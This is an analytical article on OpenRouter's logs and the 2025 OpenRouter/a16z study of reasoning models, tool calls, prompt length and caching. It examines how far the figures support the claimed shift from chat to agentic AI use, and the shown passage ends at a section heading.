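# OpenRouter data on the rise of reasoning models and agentic, long-context workloads

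## What OpenRouter records and what the 2025 study measured

OpenRouter is a commercial gateway to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It gives developers one account and one programming interface for hundreds of models from competing companies. OpenRouter passes each request to a firm that runs the chosen model, returns the reply and bills the developer. It also logs the size and type of every request. These logs cover models from many companies, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publish usage research only on their own products.

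In December 2025 OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a study of more than 100 trillion tokens from these logs. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) reported that models that reason before answering had come to handle over half of the traffic, that the average request contained about four times as much text as before, and that calls to outside software were rising. They concluded that use was moving from chat towards "agentic inference", their term for model use that runs over several steps with planning, tool calls or extended context. How well the figures support that conclusion depends first on what OpenRouter counts and whose requests it carries.

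### The platform

OpenRouter started in early 2023. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used counts from OpenRouter's public pages to track its growth from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to over 250 billion in April. In *State of AI*, a short announcement of the study on a16z's website, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) reported more than 1 trillion a day in late November. By August 2026, according to OpenRouter (2026), it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day, offered more than 400 models and had over 10 million developers and companies as users. The same post announced the company's sale to the payments firm Stripe.

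Several companies may host the same model at different prices and speeds. Developers pay OpenRouter for the convenience of a service that can choose among them, or switch to a second model when the first fails. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, give the usual fee as 5.5% on the credits a customer buys. Many people send text through OpenRouter without having heard of it, because they use an application whose developer is the customer.

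### One request in the log

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a test fails. The assistant sends the model a prompt, which is all the text in one request. This prompt contains the assistant's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, two files of code and, at the end, the programmer's question, for a total of 6,000 tokens.

The assistant has selected a reasoning model, which is trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. The model generates 300 tokens for those steps, then another 100 that contain only a tool call. A tool call is a request for outside software to do something, in this case run the test.

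OpenRouter now stores one record with the time, the model, the provider that ran it, 6,000 prompt tokens and 400 completion tokens. Completion tokens are everything the model generates, so the 400 include the 300 reasoning tokens. The record also includes response time and other performance measures, geographic routing, whether the reply was streamed, whether the user cancelled it, and whether the exchange invoked a tool. Aubakirova and colleagues took the user's region from the account's billing address, which can be wrong when a multinational firm pays from one office.

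The assistant then runs the test, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again, which produces a second record. A repair that takes twenty tool calls, one at a time, leaves about twenty-one records, and Aubakirova and colleagues list no field that links them to one job. The unit of the study is therefore the request, not the task or the conversation. Aubakirova and Midha write in their announcement that sessions have more turns, but the study does not count turns per session.

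Because requests vary in length, a category's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of requests. If nine chat requests use 1,000 tokens each and one coding assistant request uses 21,000, the coding request makes up 10% of requests but 70% of the 30,000 tokens. A reader who mistakes the token share for the request share will badly overestimate how many requests involve code.

Most of the study's headline percentages are shares of tokens, but the wording is sometimes inconsistent. The text gives programming as a share of total token volume, while the caption of the corresponding chart refers to a share of all queries. Other users of the data have preferred request counts. According to OpenRouter's data page, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used them to gauge how widely models had spread.

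### Authors, dates and money

Two of the five authors, Malika Aubakirova and Anjney Midha, worked at a16z. The other three, Alex Atallah, Chris Clark and Justin Summerville, worked at OpenRouter. According to the paper's note on contributions, OpenRouter supplied the platform and the datasets, while Aubakirova designed and carried out the analysis and prepared the paper. The study came out on 4 December 2025, and OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report* (2025) describes it as a partnership with a16z. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in January 2026.

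By then Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was an investor in OpenRouter. On 25 June 2025, OpenRouter (2025) announced $40 million of seed and Series A financing led by a16z and Menlo Ventures. According to Help Net Security's *OpenRouter raises $40 million to simplify AI model overload*, a16z led a $12.5 million seed round in February and Menlo led a $28 million Series A in April. The study lists its authors' affiliations but does not mention the investment. The a16z announcement carries only the firm's general notice that its posts may use information from portfolio companies.

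One of the study's two publishers stood to gain if the platform looked large and its data looked important. That is a reason to read the interpretation with care, but a weaker reason to doubt the counts, since outsiders can check some of them. Fradkin, and later Demirer and colleagues, compiled token totals by model from OpenRouter's public pages, though the request-level log is not public.

The records cover billions of requests over roughly two years. Most analyses of models and prices use only data from 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, and add up prompt and completion tokens by week. The authors never saw the text of prompts or replies.

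### How a request gets its topic

Aubakirova and colleagues did not have the text of prompts or replies, so they used labels to identify the type of task. OpenRouter runs a classifier inside its own systems on about 0.25% of prompts and replies and passes on only the labels. The classifier sends up to the first 1,000 characters of the prompt to a Google service, which returns one or more categories from a fixed list, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Categories that score below 0.5 are excluded. The researchers then merged Google's categories into broader groups such as programming, roleplay, translation and education.

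At about four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, the 1,000 characters the classifier read come to about 250 tokens. That is around 4% of the average OpenRouter prompt, which had passed 6,000 tokens by late 2025. The limit hardly matters for a chat message, because the question is usually short and comes early. Agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, are harder to classify because their prompts often open with standing instructions that stay the same whatever the user wants. A request for a coding agent to organize a guest list may well be labeled programming, and instructions that begin by telling the model to act as a tax lawyer could conceivably be labeled roleplay. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts fit several categories, but they report no test of how often the labels are right.

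The sample may also be less random than described. The paper calls it a random sample of all prompts, but then explains that classification applies to users who have agreed to share data in return for a discount, which Demirer and colleagues put at 1%. If only those users are eligible, the sample is random only within a self-selected group, which hospitals and law firms have more reason to avoid than hobbyists do.

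Consistent topic labels begin only in May 2025, so any statement about topics, including the growth of programming traffic, is based on about seven months of data rather than the full study period.

### Who is in the sample

Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter "a representative lens on large-scale LLM usage dynamics", citing its global scale and diversity. They are more modest in their limitations section, where they describe the data as a partial view from a single platform, say it does not cover enterprise usage, locally hosted models or closed internal systems, and ask readers to treat the results as "indicative behavioral patterns rather than definitive measurements". These two positions are difficult to reconcile, and the second is the better guide. The paper does not always follow it. For example, the authors infer from the heavy use of an expensive Claude model that enterprise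 workloads respond little to price.

Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer and a co-author of the study, estimated the company's scale in a spring 2026 talk. In the recording, *28 Trillion Tokens a Week*, he expects the company to process about 28 trillion tokens that week and says it is "probably doing something like 1%" of global inference (the running of AI models to produce output). He gives no world total or calculation. SaaStr, an outlet for software businesses, left out the "probably" in its write-up.

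The order of magnitude still looks about right. Google reported some 980 trillion tokens a month in mid-2025, or about 32 trillion a day across all its products, according to Tunguz's *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* OpenAI's developer API averaged 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025, according to Aubakirova and Midha. OpenRouter's 1 trillion a day that November was about 2.5% of those two combined, so its share of the world total was smaller still. The investment firm Activant Capital puts the share much higher, at 5–10% of global token volume. But its analysts also cite a claim by Fireworks, a company that hosts models, that it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, roughly nine times OpenRouter's volume. If both figures were right, Fireworks alone would handle roughly 45–90% of the world's tokens, which seems implausible.

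OpenRouter's users are mostly developers and hobbyists, who differ from other language model users, and this selection is a more serious problem than OpenRouter's 1% share of usage. If that 1% were random, its billions of requests would be more than enough to estimate a percentage.

Fradkin made this point eight months before the study appeared. OpenRouter's data excludes people who use ChatGPT's own app and, as far as Fradkin could tell, users of the popular code editor Cursor. In his table of the ten largest public applications for one week in April 2025, two coding assistants, Cline and Roo Code, account for 79% of the tokens. Another 13% belongs to Shapes Inc, SillyTavern and Chub AI, where people mostly chat with invented characters. The table leaves out applications that keep their usage private, so it gives only a rough picture of the platform. Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's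 customers as app developers, disproportionately young and startup-oriented, and also warn that the mix of uses probably does not match AI use in the wider economy.

OpenRouter's data also leaves out models that people run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small open models were losing share on OpenRouter, but cautioned that their total use might still have grown. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, also argues that much of the use of models under 15 billion parameters never reaches a paid service, because they are built to run on ordinary hardware.

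More than half of OpenRouter's usage comes from outside the United States, and Clark argued in his talk that trends on the platform are true global trends. But geographic spread does not answer an objection about occupation, and English still makes up 83% of the tokens. Demirer and colleagues provide better support for generalizing from OpenRouter. They compared it with Microsoft's Azure, whose customers are more likely to be established firms, and found several patterns on both platforms. For instance, most tokens on each went to models well short of the most capable ones available. However, their six main findings concern the supply, pricing and choice of models, so they don't directly support claims about agents.

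In the study, about 52% of the tokens that went to open models, those whose weights anyone can download, were labelled roleplay, compared with 15–20% for programming. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to looser content filters and easier customisation, and say the pattern resembles what one would expect from enthusiasts and independent developers. Mislabelled business prompts may inflate the roleplay share somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for most of it, because character-chat applications are prominent in Fradkin's table. The paper counts adult content as roleplay, while the web edition lists it separately. The 52% covers only open models, which carried about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Across all models on OpenRouter, Demirer and colleagues put roleplay at roughly 15% and programming at nearly half.

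Selection can distort trends as well as levels if the mix of users changes, and on OpenRouter it can change within weeks. In late November 2025, requests to xAI's models, which had been mostly about programming, suddenly broadened to include more roleplay and academic work. Aubakirova and colleagues link the change to a promotion that offered an xAI model free through certain consumer applications, which probably brought in many people who were not developers. A large application joining or leaving the platform could also change the measured trends without any individual user changing their habits.

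## The spread of reasoning models and tool calls

The log had no field marking requests that came from agents, so Aubakirova and colleagues looked for indirect signs. One is the share of tokens that goes to reasoning models, which rose from a negligible level at the start of 2025 to above 50% by late November.

This share counts every token in a request to a reasoning model, including the prompt. In the earlier example of the failing test, all 6,400 tokens count towards it, although the model used only 300 for reasoning. The authors point this out in a caption, but a reader could still take the headline to mean that half of all tokens are reasoning tokens. The real figure was roughly 3% in late 2025, because completions averaged only about 400 of some 6,400 tokens per request, and about half of the output tokens on OpenRouter were reasoning tokens, according to SaaStr's *The Real Data on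 AI Agents*, a write-up of a talk by Clark.

In the last weeks of the data, xAI's programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, had the most reasoning-model traffic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came next, followed by xAI's Grok 4 Fast and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A few weeks earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had led, with the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also near the top. By November 2026, none of these models was in the weekly top ten of OpenRouter's public rankings.

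The ranking of reasoning models excludes free launch access, and xAI gave a model away for part of the period. Aubakirova and colleagues do not say whether they also excluded free traffic from the overall share. If they included it, the giveaway may account for some of the rise past 50%.

### Why the share rose

Aubakirova and colleagues offer two explanations. On the supply side, they write that more capable releases, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, raised users' expectations of step-by-step reasoning. On the demand side, they write that users increasingly prefer models that can keep track of a task, follow logic over several steps and support agents.

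The supply explanation fits poorly with the study's ranking, since none of the three named releases is in the top five. Gemini 3 came out on 18 November 2025, less than two weeks before the data ends, and GPT-5 came out in August, when reasoning models' share had already been rising for months. The study attributes the gains of the two Grok models to xAI's aggressive rollout, competitive prices and developers' interest in its coding models. Developers who chose Grok because it was cheap would have raised the share whether or not they cared about reasoning.

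Replacing old models has the same effect. Suppose a company sorts its support emails with Gemini 2.0 Flash and moves to Gemini 2.5 Flash when Google releases it. All of the company's tokens now go to a model that can reason, although the task is the same. Developers can also switch reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the company may not be using it at all.

It is unclear whether such requests count, because the authors do not define "reasoning-optimized". Their definitions only separate open models from closed ones and Chinese models from the rest. They could have classed each model once, by its capabilities, or each request, by whether the model produced reasoning tokens.

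The question matters more because no Claude model is in the top five. Anthropic's recent Claude models can reason, but developers have to turn the feature on. The same study reports that Anthropic took over 60% of spending on programming for most of the period, and it describes Claude Sonnet 4's usage as high despite its price, so one would expect at least one Claude model among the five. Claude may have fallen short because it is expensive, which makes its share of tokens smaller than its share of spending. But the study may also have counted Claude's tokens only when reasoning was on, or not at all. In that case, a count of every model able to reason would have been well above 50%.

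Clark's figure for output tokens is some evidence that models were using reasoning rather than just having the ability, if half of the output was reasoning. The figure does not show how many requests involved reasoning, because a few requests with long reasoning can account for most of the tokens. It also does not show that users asked for reasoning, since many models reason by default.

The share shows that reasoning models became normal on OpenRouter within a year. We can't tell from it how much of the change came from a preference for reasoning and how much from low prices, promotions and the retirement of older models. Aubakirova and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the share "a leading indicator of how users want to interact with AI systems".

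### Half of the tokens, but how many requests?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, objected that reasoning models received far fewer than half of all prompts. He and the study can both be right if requests to reasoning models are larger than other requests.

Let *r* be the share of requests that go to reasoning models, and let *k* be the average size of those requests, in tokens, divided by the average size of all others. The share of tokens that goes to reasoning models is then *rk* / (*rk* + 1 − *r*), which equals one half when *r* = 1 / (*k* + 1). If their requests were ten times as large as the others, reasoning models would account for half of the tokens with 1 request in 11, or about 9%.

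A tenfold gap is more plausible for short questions than for the average OpenRouter request. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that reasoning models use hundreds of tokens on average for simple knowledge questions, and that open models use far more than the leading labs' closed models. If a question and its answer total 100 tokens, 500 reasoning tokens multiply the total by six. The average OpenRouter prompt was over 6,000 tokens long, so the same 500 tokens would add only about 8%.

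The averages in the study also limit how much of the gap reasoning could explain. If the average request has 6,000 prompt tokens and 400 completion tokens, eleven requests contain 70,400 tokens. For a tenfold gap, the one request to a reasoning model must have 35,200 tokens and the other ten must have 3,520 each. All eleven completions total only 4,400 tokens, so even if the reasoning model had generated all of them, its prompt would still have to be 30,800 tokens long.

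The same calculation for smaller gaps gives the following, assuming throughout that reasoning models handle exactly half of all tokens:

| Size of a reasoning-model request relative to others | Reasoning models' share of requests | Average tokens per reasoning-model request | Minimum average prompt in those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 6,400 | 5,600 |
| 2 times | 33% | 9,600 | 8,400 |
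| 5 times | 17% | 19,200 | 16,800 |
| 10 times | 9% | 35,200 | 30,800 |

The minimum prompts favor Lambert's side because they assume that other models generated no tokens. Even on that assumption, if prompts were equally long for all models, reasoning models would need at least 47% of requests to account for half of the tokens. Long reasoning outputs therefore cannot be the main reason for a large gap between the token share and the request share.

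Long prompts could explain how reasoning models reached half of all tokens with less than half of requests. Programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 prompt tokens, and the leading reasoning model was built for programming. If the average request to a reasoning model had 20,000 prompt tokens and 400 completion tokens, about 16% of requests would be enough for half of all tokens. So Lambert may well be right about requests, but mostly because developers send reasoning models large amounts of code. The actual share of requests depends on the average prompt length for each type of model, which Aubakirova and colleagues do not report. They could have shown it directly by plotting the share of requests next to the share of tokens.

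### Requests that end in a tool call

Tool calls are better evidence of agentic use than reasoning is, because a model can reason for a long time about a riddle and then answer it without calling a tool.

OpenRouter records a finish reason for each request, which shows why the model stopped generating, such as completing its answer, reaching a length limit or calling a tool. Aubakirova and colleagues calculate the share of all tokens on the platform that belong to requests ending in a tool call. When the coding assistant calls a tool to run the failing test, every token in that request counts, including the 6,000 prompt tokens. The last request of the job, in which the model explains the repair to the programmer, does not count because it ends in ordinary text.

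The finish reason shows that the model asked for a tool, not that the request worked, so their description of the measure as reflecting "successful tool call invocations" overstates it. In *28 Trillion Tokens a Week*, Clark explains that a call fails if the model invents a tool name, supplies the wrong parameters or produces invalid code for the request. He adds that failure rates for the same model differ between the companies that host it.

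The share rose through 2025, but Aubakirova and colleagues give no starting or final percentage in the text. They describe a spike in May, and in the edition on OpenRouter's website they attribute most of it to "one sizable account" and write that tool use otherwise rose consistently through the year. The preprint omits this explanation. A single customer could therefore visibly move a platform-wide series, and a customer of the same size with steadier use would be much harder to spot.

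Developers can also offer a model tools that it never uses. For example, a chat application might attach a web search tool to every message, and the model might answer most messages without it. OpenRouter separately measures requests in which the developer offered a tool, but the authors do not report this measure because, according to the study, OpenRouter introduced it only in September 2025. Yet their next chart is titled "Top Models by Tools Provided Volume", their discussion of it goes back to early 2025, and the text beside it switches between tools provided and tools invoked. Given the dates, the chart probably shows tool calls under the wrong title, but the authors do not explain the discrepancy.

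Whichever measure the chart shows, it suggests that tool use and reasoning did not spread together. In early 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models accounted for most of the tool-related tokens, and neither gpt-4o-mini nor Claude 3.5 is a reasoning model. An application can therefore run as an agent on a model that does not reason, and its tokens would be missing from the reasoning-model share. Tool use had spread to more models by the middle of the year. From the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained share quickly, while Grok Code Fast and the Chinese model GLM 4.5 gained less.

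### Clark's figures for Anthropic models

Clark has given percentages for Anthropic's models, based on requests rather than tokens. In the talk that SaaStr wrote up, from a time when OpenRouter was handling over a trillion tokens a day, he said the share of requests ending in a tool call had grown about fivefold in a year. TeamDay's *OpenRouter COO*, a summary of the same talk, quotes him as saying "Sub 5% to well north of 25%."

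By the spring of 2026 the rate was higher still. Clark's *28 Trillion Tokens a Week* includes a chart of Anthropic models that runs to about March. Developers offered tools in 55% of requests and the models used them in 83% of those, so about 46% of all requests ended in a tool call. Counting every request that offered tools would have put the rate 9 points higher.

Nearly half of requests end in a tool call, but the share of tasks that involve an agent could be much smaller, because an agent sends a new request after every tool call. If 49 of 50 tasks are single questions and the other is a repair by a coding agent that makes 20 tool calls, the questions produce 49 requests and the repair produces 21. Tool calls end 20 of these 70 requests, or 29%, although only 2% of the tasks involved an agent. If the repair took 42 tool calls instead, the rate would rise to 46% with no more agent tasks.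 The real mix on OpenRouter is surely less extreme, but Clark's figures could reflect more people using agents or agents working for longer, and probably reflect both.

Anthropic's traffic is probably not representative of global usage, at least in its level of tool use, although SaaStr reports that Clark considers it broadly representative of global trends. Programming and technology make up over 80% of Claude's usage on OpenRouter, and coding assistants depend on tools. Tool-call rates also differ greatly between models. MiniMax M2, built for agents by its Chinese developer, ended more than 80% of its requests in a tool call. Clark himself describes companies that use a leading model for planning and pass the tool calls to smaller, cheaper ones such as Qwen, and data from Anthropic alone would not include those calls.

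Anthropic also received only 5.8% of text requests in OpenRouter's rankings in the week beginning 2 November 2026, compared with 31.8% for DeepSeek and 19.3% for OpenAI. Even at a tool-call rate of 46%, Anthropic's requests with tool calls would make up less than 3% of all requests, so the platform's overall rate depends almost entirely on other companies' models.

The software that runs a model also affects how often it calls tools. According to SaaStr, the same model might call a tool 60% of the time with one hosting company and 40% with another. OpenRouter responded by directing agents' requests to hosts that had done well in its tests of tool calling. Better hosting could therefore raise the measured rate of tool calls without any change in what people ask for.

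Clark also took customers' questions about reliability as a sign that companies had moved agents from testing into daily use. He recalled that nobody was concerned about guaranteed uptime in March, but in July companies started to ask how often OpenRouter failed and what would happen to their agents when it did. TeamDay dates this change to 2025 and SaaStr to 2024; 2025 fits better with the rise in tool calls. The questions support Clark's reading of the tool-call data, though a company with a popular chatbot would also have reason to ask about reliability.

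## Longer prompts, short outputs and repeated context

The study's other main sign of agentic use is the length of requests, since a program that works in many steps has to keep sending the model a record of what it has done. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average completion from about 150 to 400. Prompts were therefore about ten times as long as completions at the start of the period and about fifteen times as long at the end.

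The authors attribute the longer completions mostly to reasoning tokens. If half of the output was reasoning by late 2025, as Clark reported, answers and tool calls made up the other half, about 200 tokens per request. That would mean they had grown by perhaps a third while prompts quadrupled.

The study also reports that the average request, counting prompt and completion together, grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 5,400. The starting total is consistent with the separate averages of 1,500 prompt tokens and 150 completion tokens, but the final averages of 6,000 and 400 add up to 6,400, about 1,000 more than the reported total. Averages over the same requests always add up, so the charts must cover different requests or weeks, or smooth the data differently.

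The stated periods also differ. In the text, prompts and completions grew over the past year, but the caption of the prompt chart counts from early 2024. For whole requests, the study gives a period of 20 months from late 2023, although the data ends about two years after that start. The choice of period changes the annual growth rate, because a fourfold rise in prompt length over two years is only a doubling each year.

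### Programming and the mix of requests

Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the growth in prompt length mainly to programming. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 prompt tokens, while prompts in all other categories stayed short and changed little in length. Programming's share of all tokens also grew, from roughly 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% by late November.

The 11% is hard to interpret because consistent topic labels only began in May 2025, and the study gives no method for measuring programming's share before then. Earlier labels may have missed some programming requests, making the growth look larger than it was. The final figure is more reliable, since Demirer and colleagues also put programming at nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens.

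As with reasoning models, programming can account for half of all tokens with a small minority of requests. For example, 100 requests averaging 6,000 tokens use 600,000 in total. If programming accounts for half of that total and its requests average 20,000 tokens, it makes up only 15 of the 100 requests. The other 85 average about 3,500 tokens each.

The example assumes that programming requests average 20,000 tokens, but the study reports only that they routinely exceed that length. With an average of 30,000, programming would be 10% of requests, and with 12,000 it would be 25%. The example also assumes that the labels are right, that the averages cover the same weeks, and that completions are too short to matter.

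A change in the mix of requests can raise the average prompt length without anyone sending longer prompts. If only 5 of the 100 requests had been for programming and each type of request had kept the same length, the average would have been about 4,400 tokens instead of 6,000.

But the mix cannot explain all of the growth. Without any programming requests, the average in this example would still be 3,500 tokens, more than twice the 1,500 at the start of the series. That conclusion hardly depends on the figure of 20,000. If other categories have half of the tokens and the overall average is 6,000, their requests must average at least 3,000. Prompts outside programming must therefore also have become longer, probably before May 2025, which would explain why they look flat in the labeled data. Some of them may also be coding work under another label, such as technology. Either way, the paper's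 description, "a concentrated surge tied to software development", fits the months after May 2025 better than the whole period.

The averages also don't support the study's statement that the *median* request is now part of an agent-like loop, because a few very long requests can raise the mean a lot while barely changing the median.

### Why agents send the same text again

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the application has to send everything the model needs each time. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, write the length of the *N*th prompt as

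*L*<sub>N</sub> = *S*<sub>N</sub> + *H*<sub>N</sub> + *p*<sub>N</sub>

Here *S* is the standing instructions and tool descriptions, *H* is all earlier messages and replies, and *p* is the new material, such as a user's question or a tool result. *H* grows at every step.

Suppose a coding assistant begins a repair with a prompt of 10,000 tokens, and each tool call and its result add about 1,000. The second prompt has 11,000 tokens and the twentieth has 29,000. Over the whole run the assistant sends

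20 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 19) = 390,000 prompt tokens.

Of the 390,000 tokens the assistant sent over 20 steps, only 29,000 were new. The other 361,000, or 93%, were text it had already sent. Over 40 steps, it would send 1.18 million tokens, about three times as many.

The 20 requests in this run average 19,500 tokens, close to the study's figure for programming. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute long prompts to users supplying codebases, documents and transcripts for the model to analyze. An agent that keeps its history can reach the same length from a much shorter first prompt.

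Developers can shorten or delete old messages to limit the history. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of such methods, points out that capping the size of each prompt does not cap the total sent, because the agent still resends everything under the cap at each step.

Real coding sessions repeat far more than the example does. *TraceLab* (2026) analyzed developers' sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The published data covers 43 developers and 4,265 sessions, averaging 84 requests each. *TokTier* (2026) reanalyzed this data and found that the median Claude Code request contained 126,180 repeated tokens and 857 new ones. Across all the sessions, the models received 294 tokens for each one they generated.

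### Agent experiments with OpenRouter as the baseline

Ding and colleagues compared agent requests with OpenRouter's general traffic. They modified the open-source coding assistant Cline to log every request and gave it three sets of tools, for a clock, a web browser and Google Maps. Cline connected to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for linking models to outside tools. The tasks ranged from telling the time to finding the cheapest hazelnut coffee online, and the results cover 820 completed tasks. The OpenRouter data covers 90 days, from 5 February to 5 May 2025, with daily totals of requests, prompt tokens and completion tokens for each model.

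In the OpenRouter data, the median model generated about 11 completion tokens for every 100 prompt tokens. The ratios in the agent runs were lower by a factor of 2 to 30, according to the paper, and its own sample of five models includes a larger gap:

| Model | Average prompt, OpenRouter | Average prompt, agent runs | Completion tokens per 100 prompt tokens, OpenRouter | Completion tokens per 100 prompt tokens, agent runs |
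|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28,918 | 27,268 | 2.1 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | 7,618 | 16,512 | 4.2 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,550 | 15,698 | 10.2 | 4.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 833 | 13,826 | 10.8 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2,517 | 122,331 | 9.9 | 0.18 |

Prompts were much longer in the agent runs for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose prompts on OpenRouter were already slightly longer than those in the experiment, probably because coding agents already sent much of Claude's traffic. Cline itself was one of the two coding assistants that dominated Fradkin's table of applications from April 2025. The baseline therefore includes both agents and other users, and a comparison with chat alone would probably have shown a larger difference.

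The experiment used only one agent program, Cline, which sends long instructions even when asked only for the time. Ding and colleagues found that prompts grow roughly in line with the number of tools the developer switches on. The prompt lengths in the table therefore reflect Cline and its settings as much as the tasks.

The results show that agents produce long prompts and short outputs, but other applications can too. A roleplay application may resend the character's description and the whole conversation with every message, and a lawyer may attach a long contract to a single question. Prompt length is therefore weaker evidence of agent use than tool calls are.

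### Cached text and its price

Providers can store the intermediate results that a model computes for a prompt. If the next prompt opens with exactly the same text, the model only has to process what comes after it. The reused part counts as cached prompt tokens, and providers charge much less for it.

Agents benefit from caching because they usually add new material at the end of the prompt. If an agent deletes an old message from the middle of its history, everything after that point counts as new again. Stored results also expire. In the coding sessions that *TokTier* reanalyzed, the cached share of a prompt averaged 96% when less than a minute had passed since the previous request, and 17% after more than an hour.

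In OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), Peter Walker reports that cached prompt tokens rose from about 60% of all agentic tokens in January 2026 to just under 90% in September. OpenRouter counts tokens as agentic if they come from API keys that it classes as agentic by their behavior. Output, including reasoning, was only around 1% of these tokens, and new prompt text was most of the rest. On keys classed as human, output was about 12% and new prompt text was still the majority.

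Providers became much better at reusing repeated text, so the rise from 60% to 90% doesn't necessarily mean that agents repeated more of it. The median provider took 44% of agentic prompt tokens from its cache in January and 85% in September. Much of the text counted as new in January was probably repeated text that the provider processed again.

Cache shares measured outside OpenRouter are even higher. In *TraceLab*, about 96% of prompt tokens came from the cache. The share was 97.5% when a request followed a tool result but 84.4% when it followed a message from the developer, since people take longer to reply than software does. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares agent programs, includes a log of the AI use in its own research. In that log, 97.1% of the input came from the cache, and there were 437 input tokens for each output token. These measurements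 all come from heavy users of coding agents, so it is unsurprising that OpenRouter's figure for agents of every kind is somewhat lower.

Walker illustrates the effect on cost with the prices of Claude Sonnet 5 in October 2026. The example takes a million agentic tokens, of which 87% are cached, 12% are new prompt text and 1% are output:

| Type of token | Share of tokens | Price per million | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
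|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached prompt | 87% | $0.20 | $0.17 | $1.74 |
| New prompt | 12% | $2.00 | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| Output | 1% | $10.00 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total | 100% | | $0.51 | $2.08 |

Without caching, the provider would also charge $2.00 per million tokens for the repeated text, and the bill would be four times as high. With caching, a third of the cost comes from the repeated text, which is 87% of the tokens, and almost a fifth comes from output, which is 1% of the tokens.

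The example leaves out the extra fee that some providers charge for storing text the first time. If that fee added 25% to the price of all new prompt text, it would add $0.06 to the total, bringing it to $0.57, so the omission changes little. Caching saves more when a larger share of the prompt is cached. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one company, 99.3% of the prompt tokens sent to Claude Opus came from the cache, and caching reduced the cost by 88.6%, compared with about 75% in Walker's example.

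### Token growth and work done

In the 2025 study's totals, a token that a model processes for the twentieth time counts as much as a new one. OpenRouter's later headlines often use raw totals too, such as "Tokens rose 37% in October" for October 2026. In the repair example, going from 20 steps to 25 would raise prompt tokens by 41%, to 550,000, with no increase in the number of repairs.

Cached tokens, which represent repeated text, account for nearly all of the recent relative growth in token use on OpenRouter, according to an August 2026 a16z newsletter quoted in PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*. Some of this is again due to better caching, which moves repeated text from the uncached category to the cached one. Uncached tokens fell from about 40% of agentic tokens in January to about 10% in September. If total agentic tokens had quadrupled over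 those months, the number of uncached tokens would have stayed about the same.

The number of tokens needed for the same work also varies widely. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash used an average of 875,887 prompt tokens per task and GPT-4o-mini used 89,604. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that even when the same agent repeats the same coding problem, the most expensive runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* describes a company that sent 15.31 billion prompt tokens to Claude Opus in one period and 900 million to an open model on its own servers in another. Its developers produced comparable amounts of code in both periods.

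Some of the additional tokens come from agents that are failing. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews research on coding agents, reports that failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones and that accuracy peaks at an intermediate level of token use. Agents use the additional tokens to reopen the same files, retry in loops and continue after finding a solution that passes the tests. Ding and colleagues likewise saw prompts grow out of control when a tool call kept failing, because each retry resent the history along with the latest error.

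Giving an agent fewer tokens can also raise the cost. In one experiment described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took more steps to recover the missing information.

The model still needs the repeated history to choose its next step, and the provider needs memory to store it. Token totals are a reasonable guide to how much text providers handle, which matters for planning data centers. New prompt text and output would better measure the work done because they exclude the repetition, but they would still count a failed repair the same as a successful one.

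## Agent traffic, human traffic and the claim of a shift from chat

Reasoning, tool calls and prompt length all increased in the same year, and wider use of agents would raise all three. Programming, the field with the best-known agents, also had the longest prompts and a fast-growing share of tokens. Each of the three increases could have another cause, such as cheap models, one large account or pasted documents, but it would be something of a coincidence if unrelated causes had produced them all at once.

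That is the best case for the conclusion of Aubakirova and colleagues, who call agentic inference "the new default". But the signs overlap, which weakens the case. If programmers moved to a coding assistant that runs on a reasoning model, that change alone would raise reasoning models' share of tokens, the share of tokens in tool calls, the average prompt length and programming's share. Together the signs are good evidence that coding assistants grew, but much weaker evidence about other uses. Aubakirova and colleagues are also less certain than their heading suggests. They end the discussion by writing that agentic inference will take over most of the traffic "soon enough, if not already".

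### The median request

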